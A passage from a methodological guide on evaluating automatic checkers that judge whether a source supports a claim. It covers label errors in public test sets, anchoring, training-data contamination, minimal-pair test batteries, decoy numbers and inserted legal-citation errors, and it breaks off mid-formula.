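5. Have them discuss their disagreements, or bring in a third person, and keep the two original labels as well as the final one.
6. Lock away some of the leaflets, with all their claims, until the checker's prompt and threshold are final.

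Skipping step 2 can make the labels in a whole test set unreliable. The LLM-AggreFact collection leaves out the human labels from FActScore because the annotators could have consulted different Wikipedia articles than the retrieval system found. According to *MiniCheck*, a considerable share of those labels appear wrong for a checker that sees only the retrieved text.

For step 3, it helps to know where annotators get stuck. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sorted 159 claims with debatable labels by the main cause of the doubt:

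| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The source gives part of a person's name and the claim gives the full name |
| Language | 30% | A key phrase has more than one meaning |
| Background knowledge | 20% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10% | The source has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000 |
| Other | 3% | |

A labelling rule should specify in advance how to handle each of these cases, as well as partial support and claims that can't be understood on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." Seo and colleagues had a language model discard claims like this before anyone judged support. Their filter was deliberately strict and removed about 42% of the claims.

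The choice of annotators matters as well. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had three crowd workers label each of 400 items from older test sets. The workers' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.07). Two experts reached 0.49 on a set of disputed items, and 0.85 after discussing their differences. The 0.49 is the better guide to how clear the task is, because the experts' answers were no longer independent after the discussion.

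### Finding enough unsupported claims

If 92.5% of the leaflet claims are supported, a random sample of 800 will contain only about 60 unsupported ones, too few to estimate the TNR precisely. The hospital can get more by oversampling. In this invented example, a rough checker divides 20,000 claims into a suspicious group and the rest, and annotators label 400 claims from each group without knowing which group each came from.

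| Group | All claims | Labelled | Weight | Unsupported | Of these, rejected by the checker under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 200 | 160 |
| The rest | 18,000 | 400 | 45 | 12 | 3 |

The weight is the number of claims that each labelled claim stands for. It restores the real mix:

unsupported claims ≈ 200 × 5 + 12 × 45 = 1,540, or 7.7% of 20,000

weighted TNR = (160 × 5 + 3 × 45) / 1,540 = 61%

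Without weights, the TNR would be 163/212, or 77%, which is too high because the sample contains too many of the errors that even a rough checker can spot. The hospital also can't label only the suspicious group to save money, because it would then never see the errors that both checkers miss. The weighted TNR depends heavily on 12 claims, so its confidence interval will be wide, and labelling more of "the rest" would narrow it most.

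### What the public sets contain

Most developers start with a public test set. These sets differ so much in their claims, base rates and rules that a checker's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on another.

| Set | Where the claims come from | Size | Share unsupported | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (2022) | Summaries, dialogue, fact-checking, paraphrases | 11 older datasets | 48% to 89% in four of them | Two labels |
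| LLM-AggreFact (2024) | Summarisers, language models, search engines, Wikipedia | About 13,000 test claims in the first version | 40% (10% to 77% by dataset) | Partial support counts as unsupported |
| FaithBench (2024) | Summaries by ten language models | 750 summaries | Depends on how one counts the two middle labels | Consistent, benign, questionable, hallucinated |
| ClearFacts (2025) | 14 public datasets, including 11 from LLM-AggreFact | 1,590 claims | 44% | Two labels, without ambiguous claims |
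| Leung and colleagues (2026) | One research report, partly with deliberate errors | 624 citations | 82% | Any missing or contradicted fact fails the claim |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues (2026) | Numbers in papers by AI agents | 211 numbers | 25% | The value must belong to the right experiment |

The older sets contain many errors that a current language model would seldom make. TRUE includes pairs of near-identical sentences written to test paraphrase detection, and summaries from systems of around 2020. LLM-AggreFact is closer to real use because it excludes datasets in which a model was asked to make errors, but most of its claims come from models of 2023 or earlier. The two sets from 2026 are more up to date but small and narrow. The hospital would learn little about checking leaflets from any of these sets.

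*FaithBench* (2024) used summaries from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that automatic detectors were right only about 50% of the time. The choice of articles explains much of this low score. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), *FaithBench*'s developers picked articles with summaries on which detectors often disagreed. If detectors split evenly on a summary, half of them must be wrong whatever the true label is. With a different prompting method, OpenAI's o3-mini later reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the same set.

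*AttributionBench* (2024), a test set for checkers of cited answers, likewise reported that the task was very hard for GPT-4 and for a specially trained GPT-3.5. These results are now out of date. In 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a best average balanced accuracy of 79.5% on the current version of LLM-AggreFact, about five points above the largest original MiniCheck model's score on the first version. Either the claims that checkers still misjudge are very difficult, or some of the labels are wrong.

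### When models and labels disagree

Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels by examining claims where language models disagreed with the label. They had four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,749 claims from 14 public datasets, about half of them labelled "supported". At least one model disagreed with the label on about 40% of the claims.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then screened the explanations behind these verdicts for whether they covered the whole claim, matched the verdict and used sound steps. This left 344 claims. Two of the researchers read each one and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

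They concluded that 117 claims had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model had made a mistake on only 68. The wrong labels make up 6.7% of the original 1,749 claims and the ambiguous claims 9.1%. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these shares to the full public datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the claims. The shares may also be too low for their own sample, since nobody inspected the other 1,405 claims.

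They then made two new sets. ClearFacts contains the 1,590 unambiguous claims, with the 117 labels corrected, and GrayFacts contains the 159 ambiguous claims with their original labels. The table shows the five of the nine checkers that scored highest before the corrections. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Checker | Before corrections | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
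|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

A developer relying on the original labels would have picked the small MiniCheck model over o1, but o1 scores four points higher than MiniCheck with the corrected labels.

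The GrayFacts scores are far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggest that the original datasets treated ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that a claim could enter GrayFacts only if at least one language model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to do badly.

GrayFacts is more useful for showing how strict a checker is. Going by the published shares for each type of ambiguity, o1 accepted about 86% of these claims and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 56%. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1 accepted about 60%. Examples probably convey a labelling rule better than a general instruction does. The nine examples also raised o1's score on ClearFacts to 88.7, the best in the study.

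### Does this kind of review favour language models?

If language models choose which labels people review, the corrected set may make language models look more accurate than they are. Seo and colleagues therefore left the four models that had chosen the labels out of their ranking. This may not remove the bias, because different models tend to make similar judgements. When Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B judge pairs on which GPT-4o and a human had disagreed, it mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

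A small calculation shows when the objection matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and checkers A and B each judge 90% of the claims correctly, with independent errors. Reviewers recheck every label that A contradicts.

| Review | A's measured accuracy | B's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Reviewers are always right | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Reviewers wrongly side with A in a fifth of the cases where A is mistaken | 92.4% | 88.1% |

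Letting A choose the claims gives it an advantage of less than one point if the reviewers are always right, but more than four points if A's explanations sometimes mislead them. This is a real risk in Seo and colleagues' study, because the reviewers read the model's explanation, and only after another model had approved it.

Removing ambiguous claims adds another bias, which raises A's score. Suppose the label of an ambiguous claim is close to random. If A happens to agree with the label, nobody reviews the claim and it counts as a correct answer, but if A disagrees, the claim is removed and doesn't count as an error.

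Nahum and colleagues used a safer procedure, in which a panel of four language models judged 640 items from four of the TRUE datasets. Two experts then relabelled the items where the panel disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. Based on the published percentages, the experts overturned about 84 of the 182 disputed original labels. The error rate in the original labels ranged from 6% in a paraphrase dataset to 21% in a dialogue dataset.

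The correction shifted the rankings in the same direction as in the later study. GPT-4, which was on the panel, rose from third to first by AUC, and DeBERTa, a small trained model, fell from second to eighth. But the correction doesn't seem to have helped only the models that chose the items, because GPT-4o was not on the panel and its AUC rose by 0.10, as much as that of PaLM 2, a panel member. DeBERTa may have fallen partly because Nahum and colleagues had trained it on other items from the same datasets, where it could have learned the original annotators' mistakes.

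Neither study can rule out errors shared by the models and the original annotators, because nobody reviewed the labels on which the models and annotators agreed. A blind review of a random sample of those labels would show how common such errors are.

### Labelling with the checker's verdict in view

Showing annotators the checker's verdict saves time but may bias their labels towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Thakur and colleagues collected labels with and without the verdict as part of TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. Trained judges read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. They labelled 22 topics without seeing a verdict and 14 other topics after seeing GPT-4o's label.

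| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published figures | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o chose "full", the human chose "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

If the two groups of topics were equally difficult, showing the judges GPT-4o's label eliminated more than a third of their disagreements with it. It did not eliminate the most extreme ones, where GPT-4o found full support and the human found none. The judges seem to have accepted GPT-4o's label in borderline cases and overruled it when they thought it was plainly wrong, as one would expect from anchoring.

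But some of the extra agreement may reflect better labels. Thakur and colleagues found that judges working from the text sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and seeing GPT-4o's label could have prompted them to look again. Some judges also accepted claims that the passage did not support, possibly because they relied on outside knowledge, as language models do. The later reassessment favoured GPT-4o over the original judges, but it can't show whether the extra agreement came from better labels or from anchoring. It covered only pairs on which the judge and GPT-4o disagreed, and if GPT-4o's label had anchored the judges, the resulting errors would be in pairs where they agreed.

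Researchers could separate anchoring from real help by showing annotators the same pairs with a correct label, a deliberately wrong one or none, chosen at random. The share of wrong labels that annotators adopt would measure the anchoring. Until someone has done this for a given task, labels made with a checker's verdict in view are a poor test of that checker. In this study, such labels would have raised the checker's apparent accuracy from 56% to 72%.

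### How wrong labels limit the measured TNR

Suppose 10% of the claims labelled "unsupported" are in fact supported. A perfect checker will accept them, but the test will count each one as a false acceptance, so the checker's measured TNR will be 90% instead of 100%.

For an imperfect checker, let e be the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong. If the mislabelled claims are about as hard as the others, then

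measured TNR = (1 − e) × TNR + e × (1 − TPR)

With a true TNR of 80%, a TPR of 90% and e at 10%, the measured TNR is 73%.

When most claims are supported, even careful annotators can produce a large e. Suppose that 925 of 1,000 claims are supported and that one annotator mislabels 2% of claims of either kind. The annotator labels about 18.5 supported claims and 73.5 unsupported ones as "unsupported". About one in five of those labels is wrong (e ≈ 20%), so a perfect checker would have a measured TNR of about 80%. If two annotators make independent mistakes and always resolve their disagreements correctly, e falls to about 0.5%. The real improvement will be smaller because annotators tend to mislabel the same claims, but it is still a strong reason to have two people label every claim.

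Seo and colleagues' corrections suggest that this problem occurs in public datasets. The number of supported claims in their sample rose by about 21, even though they also removed ambiguous claims. At least 69 of the 117 wrong labels must therefore have been "unsupported" labels on claims that the source supports. That is about 8% of the original "unsupported" labels, so a perfect checker's measured true negative rate (TNR) would have been at most about 92%.

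The worst case was AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, where at least 14 of 47 "unsupported" labels were wrong. Measured against those labels, a perfect checker would have had a TNR of about 70% at best. The sample is small, but wrong labels may help explain why the best of the 18 checkers in *MiniCheck*'s main results had a balanced accuracy of only 69.9% on this dataset.

### Test items in the training data

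A measured score can also be too high. Public test sets are on the web, often with their labels, so a language model may have learned some of the answers in training. If a checker with a true accuracy of 80% has memorised 5% of the items, its measured accuracy rises to 81%. One point is enough to swap the top two systems on a leaderboard where they are less than a tenth of a point apart.

Nahum and colleagues point out that a model which had memorised a dataset would tend to repeat its wrong labels rather than contradict them. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the errors their panel found. Developers can test for contamination by running the checker on items whose published labels are known to be wrong. If its answers match the wrong labels much more often than its error rate on similar new items would predict, those items were probably in its training data. A measured TNR above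 the limit set by label errors is also a warning sign of contamination.

A checker can have an advantage without having seen the test items. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) tested checkers on answers from Microsoft's New Bing, which ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the best checker, with an accuracy of about 85%, and the paper cautions that this overlap may have biased the result. Training data can also come from the same collection as the test data. The MiniCheck developers generated synthetic documents from roughly 400 claims, some of which came from the same work as WiCE, one of their test datasets. There is no sign that this helped, since the model's balanced accuracy on WiCE rose from 72.2% to 75.5% when they left those synthetic examples out of training.

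New items are the best protection against memorised labels. The TREC organisers took their topics from Bing searches made around July 2024, close to the deadline for the systems' answers. The models' training data probably still included the web passages, so a judge may have been trained on some of the facts, but it could not have been trained on the labels. The hospital can do the same by adding recent leaflets to its locked-away set. It also has to keep those labels off the web and out of any service that may train on users' input.

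## Which tests force a checker to say no?

A tester can take a claim that the source supports and change the claim or the source so that the support disappears. The tester then knows that the right answer is no, without needing an annotator to label the item. A set of these items can also cover errors that are too rare in ordinary samples to measure.

### Thirteen tests from one source

The blood-pressure source needs a few more sentences to cover the main kinds of error:

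> Source: "The trial began in March 2021 and enrolled 412 adults with high blood pressure. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure was 6 mmHg lower with the drug than with placebo. In the 90 participants over 65, systolic pressure was 11 mmHg lower with the drug. Some participants on the drug reported dizziness. The drug may reduce headaches. Participants who slept longer had lower blood pressure. The trial was too short to assess strokes."

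The table pairs each unsupported item with a supported control that differs from it as little as possible. The checker gets the full source unless a cell lists a change.

| Test | Unsupported item | Supported control |
|---|---|---|
| Source removed | "After 12 weeks, systolic pressure was 6 mmHg lower with the drug than with placebo", with no source | The same claim with the full source |
| Same topic, fact missing | The same claim, with the sentence about the 6 mmHg result deleted from the source | The same claim with the full source |
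| True, but not in the source | "High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke" | The same claim, with "High blood pressure makes strokes more likely" added to the source |
| Source contradicts common knowledge | "High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke", with "High blood pressure makes strokes less likely" added to the source | "High blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke", with the same altered source |
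| Changed number | "The trial enrolled 472 adults" | "The trial enrolled 412 adults" |
| Changed entity | "The trial enrolled adults with diabetes" | "The trial enrolled adults with hypertension" |
| Changed date | "The trial started in March 2012" | "The trial started in March 2021" |
| Negation | "Systolic pressure was not lower with the drug than with placebo" | "Systolic pressure was not higher with the drug than with placebo" |
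| Changed quantifier | "All participants on the drug felt dizzy" | "Some participants on the drug felt dizzy" |
| Dropped hedge | "The drug reduces headaches" | "The drug might reduce headaches" |
| Correlation turned into cause | "Sleeping longer lowers blood pressure" | "People in the trial who slept longer had lower blood pressure" |
| One unsupported part | "The trial enrolled 412 adults and showed that the drug prevents strokes" | "The trial enrolled 412 adults and was too short to assess strokes" |
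| Right number, wrong group | "In participants over 65, systolic pressure was 6 mmHg lower with the drug" | "In participants over 65, systolic pressure was 11 mmHg lower with the drug" |

Removing the source is the crudest test. Deleting a single sentence is harder to notice because the rest of the source stays on topic. The claims about stroke risk test whether a checker relies on its own knowledge. When the altered source contradicts common knowledge, the checker should accept a false claim and reject a true one, so a checker that judges truth instead of support gets both wrong.

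The controls also have to block shortcuts. Both negation items contain "not", so a checker can't tell them apart by that word alone. The entity control uses "hypertension", which does not appear in the source, so a checker that only looks for copied words will wrongly reject it. A simple text search can solve the changed-number pair because 472 appears nowhere in the source, but it can't solve the wrong-group pair because both 6 and 11 appear there. A good battery therefore includes many wrong details that occur elsewhere in the source.

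Each unsupported item should have only one change. If a claim has both a wrong date and a wrong number, a rejection doesn't show which error the checker detected.

### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the checker accepts the supported item and rejects the unsupported one. The table shows what five invented checkers would do with 100 pairs. For the coin toss and the last two checkers, it assumes that errors on the two items in a pair are independent.

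| Checker | Both right | Accepts both | Rejects both | Both wrong | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
| TPR 96%, TNR 24% | 23 | 73 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 23% |
| TPR 60%, TNR 60% | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36% |

A checker that always says yes or always says no scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero on pair accuracy. The very lenient checker also does slightly worse than a coin toss. Because pair accuracy doesn't distinguish always saying yes from always saying no, a report should also include the number of pairs in which the checker accepts both and the number in which it rejects both. These counts show whether it is too lenient or too strict.

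Pair accuracy also exposes a checker that ignores the source or the claim. If only the source changes within a pair, a checker that uses only the claim will give the same verdict both times and get one wrong. Pairs in which only the claim changes catch a checker that uses only the source, so a test battery needs both kinds.

When a paper reports only the TPR and TNR on paired items, the pair accuracy must still lie within certain limits:

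TPR + TNR − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ the smaller of TPR and TNR

The upper limit holds because a pair counts as correct only if the verdicts on both members are correct. A checker reaches the lower limit if it never gets both members of a pair wrong, because each error then makes a different pair incorrect. For a checker that returns a score, the calculation has to use the threshold that will apply in practice, because the checker can rank the two members correctly and still get one verdict wrong.

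### Where the method comes from

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words with different meanings that differ by a single sound. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to contrast sets, which are groups of slightly edited versions of one test item, usually with a different correct answer. Its measure, contrast consistency, counts a set as correct only if the model gets the original and every edited version right. With one edited version per set, this is pair accuracy.

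Researchers who knew the material well wrote contrast sets, which group an original test item with edited versions of it, for ten existing datasets. In NLVR2, which resembles support checking, a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The researchers changed either the sentence ("two dogs" to "three dogs", for example) or one of the photographs. The tested model was right on 76.4% of the original items and 61.1% of the edited ones, but it got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. Guessing would do so in roughly 12% of sets, since each has about three items.

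To check whether the edited items were just harder or badly labelled, Gardner and colleagues had team members answer items from four of the datasets that others had written. Human accuracy on film reviews fell by only 0.4 points, compared with 9.6 for the model. On Quoref, a reading test, human accuracy fell by 6.8 points, nearly half the model's 15.1-point drop, so some of those edited items were probably harder or less clear.

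They also advise against choosing edits based on a model's answers. A set built around one model's mistakes will be unfairly hard for that model and may miss the weaknesses of others. Writing an edit took one to three minutes for most datasets. At that pace, writing 60 unsupported items for each of the 13 tests above would take 13 to 39 hours, plus time to write controls and check labels.

Schuster and colleagues built the symmetric FEVER set by taking two opposite claims at a time and pairing each with two opposite sources. The set has 956 claim-source pairs, all labelled either supported or refuted. They left out claims with too little evidence because such cases are easy to generate. Every unsupported claim in the set therefore contradicts its source, so the set can't be used to test whether a checker accepts claims that only add information missing from the source.

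Later training methods improved accuracy on this set, but many errors remained. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that a method by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, which reduces reliance on cues in the claim, raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER items fell slightly, from 86.0% to 84.5%.

VitaminC, another fact-checking dataset, is based on the fact that Wikipedia articles change over time. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), it pairs a claim with two passages in very similar language, one that supports the claim and one that contradicts it. To judge both correctly, a checker has to change its verdict when the passage changes.

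### Nineteen ways to spoil a cited claim

The most detailed recent list of edits comes from the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, the test that Leung and colleagues used to compare eight LLM judges. Its 19 types fall into five rough groups:

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Wrong detail | date; number; person or organisation; place; person credited with a statement or discovery; order of magnitude; one key detail in an otherwise correct claim |
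| Wrong strength | exaggeration; understatement; a specific truth extended too broadly |
| Wrong meaning | negation; a subtle shift in meaning; cause and effect swapped |
| Added material | an invented detail; a mixture of true and false elements; a fact from another topic; a completely off-topic claim |
| Wrong source or time | a citation to a real page on the wrong topic; old information presented as current |

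In one example, the claim describes the Taylor series, a way to approximate mathematical functions, as a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook page is relevant, but it defines Taylor series as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

The name of an edit doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to detect. The judges rejected nearly all the claims with a subtle shift in meaning, but only about 86% of those with an understatement. These rates are hard to interpret because the judges also rejected many supported claims, and the benchmark has no matched controls showing how often they would have rejected the same claims before the edit. Some claims also have more than one edit. Adding the original version of each edited claim, where the source supports that version, would turn much of the benchmark into minimal pairs.

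The list includes swapped cause and effect but not correlation presented as causation, and it has no separate type for a dropped hedge. Anyone testing a checker for medical or scientific text would need to add both.

### Decoy values

A program can automatically generate false numerical claims that a checker should reject. Alfaqeeh and colleagues created decoys by slightly changing the numbers in papers written by AI agents and leaving the surrounding words alone. If a paper reports 0.4583, for instance, the decoy is 0.4590.

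The test used 1,351 claims. A checker that searched the agents' result files for a matching value accepted 87% or 88% of the decoys (the paper gives both figures), because the files contain so many numbers that a wrong value usually matches one of them. The paper's strict checker, which also considers the surrounding words, accepted only 1.3%.

The strict checker had some advantage in this test because it was built to resist this kind of error. It already requires each number to score better than up to ten neighbouring values, which serve as decoys. The test used a neighbour outside those ten, so it wasn't circular, but a decoy test is more informative about checkers that don't use decoys.

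A tester can also create unsupported claims from ordinary text by changing an exact number, such as "412 adults" to "419 adults". This takes no judgement, and the tester can repeat it for every exact number in a document. Approximate numbers need more care, because a source that reports 412 adults still supports a claim of "about 400" or "about 410".

### Errors inserted into legal briefs

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test from a field where false citations have real consequences. They and others have found more than 1,000 court filings with citations that an AI system apparently made up. Their set, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written briefs were likely, and half of these excerpts contain inserted errors. The five types of error follow mistakes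 in real filings:

| Error | Example of an edit | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Replace the citation with one that leads nowhere | Most |
| The name belongs to another case | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson* | Most |
| Wrong page | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 18.2% |
| Altered quotation | "falls within" becomes "resides within" | 82.6% |
| Misstated ruling | "These rules" becomes "Any private policies" | 84.0% |

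As an agent that could search legal databases and the web, GPT-5 found 82.8% of the errors, but only 47.6% of the passages it flagged contained one. Without the search tools, it found 63.1%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

These figures combine two abilities, finding the right source and judging whether it supports the text. The low score for page numbers mostly reflects trouble finding the right source, because free databases usually lack the official page numbers. Without them, no checker could reliably reject a wrong page. A test set for support checkers should contain only items that can be judged from the supplied source.

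Missing sources cause the opposite problem. The test included 129 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. GPT-5 flagged 24.0% of them as errors, and Qwen3.5 flagged 65.9%. These are false alarms if the test is whether a case exists. But for a support checker that may use only the supplied source, "unsupported" would be the correct verdict. The same item can therefore have opposite labels, depending on which question the checker must answer.

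### Running every judge on the unaltered version

The best recent example of matched controls comes from a related task, judging the steps in a mathematical argument. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 worked solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. Each judge saw the earlier steps and the altered one and decided whether it followed, much as a checker decides whether a source supports a claim.

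Mittal and Arike then reran each judge with the original step in place. The pair accuracy ranges in the table come from the formula above.

| Judge | Altered steps rejected | Original steps rejected | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65% to 70% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 82% to 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71% to 83% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but also rejected nearly three in ten correct ones, so its pair accuracy is at most 70.4%. That is below the lowest possible figure for either of the other judges. Without the correct steps as controls, DeepSeek-V3.1 would have looked like the best judge.

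False alarms were even more common when the judges had to search a whole solution for a faulty step, with errors reported in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. A request to find the faulty step may encourage a judge to name one, and a whole solution also gives it more steps to object to. A tester who used only altered solutions would have seen detection rates of 88% to 94% and missed the false alarms. These judges are 2025 models and the task is mathematics, so the specific rates are weak evidence of how current support checkers perform.

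### Checking that the edit worked

Editing a claim or its source doesn't always remove the support. If the claim "The trial enrolled more than 400 adults" is changed to "more than 300 adults", the source still supports it. Deleting the supporting sentence from the source also fails if the source repeats the fact elsewhere. Each failed edit leaves a wrong gold label, so if 3 of 60 edits fail, a perfect checker has a pair accuracy of 95%.

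Some edits should make a checker say no only under a particular labelling rule. Liu and colleagues altered quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, deliberately keeping the meaning. The altered quotations are wrong because the court did not use those words, but if the rule is only that the source must support the content, the correct verdict is "supported". The tester therefore has to choose the rule before writing the edits.

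Random deletion is especially unreliable. In another part of their study, Mittal and Arike removed some of the middle steps from the same solutions and asked judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which had access to the full solution and the deleted steps. Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, its average rating was 2.17, so many solutions apparently still contained much of the necessary reasoning. The judges' averages were about 2.9 to 3.3, which suggests that they were too generous, but the reference ratings came from a single model. For a support test, it is safer to delete a specific sentence that the claim depends on, then check whether the same information appears elsewhere in the source.

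The most direct way to validate an item is to have people judge it without knowing which version it is. Schuster and colleagues asked two people to label a random 285 of their 956 pairs. The labels matched the intended ones in 94% of cases, with a kappa of 0.88, and 2% of the pairs had typos or grammatical errors. Reviewers should see the members of a pair separately and in random order, because if they see both together, they can spot the edit and guess the intended label without reading the source.

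Mittal and Arike rely on more indirect evidence. All three judges rejected 79.8% of the altered steps, and o4-mini's detection rate varied with the type of edit, from 81% for moderate rewrites to 100% for the five complete rewrites. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and with only 37 moderate rewrites, the 81% could easily be 10 points too high or too low. One of their examples changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is also true. It is a good test item only if the earlier steps require 5! and not 4!, and a person would have to read the solution to confirm this.

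Passages used as correct controls need checking too. In the legal study, GPT-5 found more than ten citation errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. A test that treated those passages as correct would count a checker's correct rejections as false alarms.

An edit can also leave traces that reveal the answer. In *CoVeGAT*, Bader, Arunkumar and colleagues (2025) collected 500 genuine claim-quotation pairs and 500 slightly altered ones. Seven language models, including GPT-4o, were right at most 82.5% of the time, while a simple classifier built on a small language model reached 96.4%. Bader and colleagues take this as evidence for simple methods. But the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the edits, which the language models could not do because they received no training examples.

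A tester can look for such traces by training a classifier on only the claims from half of the pairs and testing it on the claims from the other half. Accuracy clearly above 50% means the wording predicts the label. Pairs that share a claim but have different sources avoid this problem, although the edited sources could have traces of their own.

The tester should not use the checker under test to decide which items to keep. If the tester discards every edit that the checker accepts, assuming those edits failed, the checker's TNR will be 100%. Using a different language model for this step is better but still risky, because different models often make the same mistakes.

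### Are inserted errors too easy?

Inserted errors may be easier to detect than the errors language models make by themselves, so a checker could pass every test that uses them and still do badly in use. There is some evidence that they are easier, since Chen and colleagues' detector did far better on text that a model had invented on request than on naturally occurring errors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues give a more detailed comparison because they tested the same rules on decoy values and on real claims that people had labelled. Each row of the table adds one requirement to those in the row above.

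| Rule for accepting a number | Decoys accepted | Unsupported claims accepted, of 53 | Traceable claims accepted, of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere in the files | 87.4% | 50 | 158 |
| Large data tables do not count | 71.7% | 48 | 158 |
| The surrounding words match | 18.9% | 8 | 95 |
| The number beats its neighbours | 1.3% | 7 | 78 |

The complete checker accepted 1.3% of the decoys but 13% of the real unsupported claims. Adding the last requirement cut false acceptances of decoys from 18.9% to 1.3%, but on real claims it prevented only one more false acceptance and caused 17 more traceable claims to fail. Testing only on decoys would have greatly overstated the value of this requirement.

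The two sets contain different kinds of error, so the gap doesn't prove that inserted errors are always easier to catch. A decoy is a number that was never reported, while most of the unsupported claims were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. If errors of that second kind were inserted, they might well be just as hard for the checker to catch. Much of the problem may therefore come from choosing the wrong edits rather than from insertion itself.

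Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real filings and advise treating the set as a lower bound on the task's difficulty. To make the set more realistic, they added 300 statements in which a language model described the main ruling of a court case. They checked each statement by hand against a commercial legal database and found only 42 correct. The models made these errors without being asked to, but they had only the citation and the year, so their mistakes may be cruder than those of a model that drafts a brief with the court's opinion at hand.

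People can also write text designed to make a checker give the wrong verdict. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys these attacks.

The usual answer to the objection is to collect natural errors. Annotators label claims from the system that the checker will be used on, and the unsupported ones become test items. Correcting each error with as few changes as possible then gives a supported control that still forms a minimal pair with the original. Ramprasad and Wallace, for example, used summaries that people had labelled inconsistent and then corrected.

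The drawback is the amount of labelling. If 92.5% of claims are supported, annotators would have to label about 10,400 claims to find 780 unsupported ones (60 for each of 13 types). The types would not come in equal numbers, and some might not appear at all. The annotators will also miss some errors, probably the same subtle ones a checker would miss.

It takes less work to collect a few natural errors and use them as patterns for new edits. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that some papers reported a baseline's result as the new method's, or a single run as an average over several. In one case, the unsupported number matched a program's running time. For the blood-pressure trial, a tester could report the placebo group's result as the drug group's, or one hospital's result as the whole trial's.

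The natural errors can then show whether the new edits are hard enough. If a checker rejects 95% of the edits but only 60% of the natural errors with the same pattern, the edits are too easy. With 20 natural errors, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% would run from about 39% to 78%, which is wide but still well below the rejection rate for the edits.

Even a realistic battery is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. Gardner and colleagues point out that a model that fails on an edited item in a contrast set has not learned the right distinction, but a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody wrote. A battery also contains equal numbers of supported and unsupported items and whatever mix of errors the tester chose, so its error rates don't predict how many mistakes a checker will make on ordinary text. To estimate that, a developer needs a random sample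 of real claims with human labels.

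## Can a checker's known errors be corrected for, or outvoted?

Developers who know a checker's TPR and TNR can use them to correct the share of claims it accepts. This can give an accurate overall figure, but it doesn't change the verdict on any single claim. Combining several checkers can change individual verdicts, but it helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

### Working back to the true rate

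The correction starts from the earlier formula for a checker's acceptance rate, here called the observed rate:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

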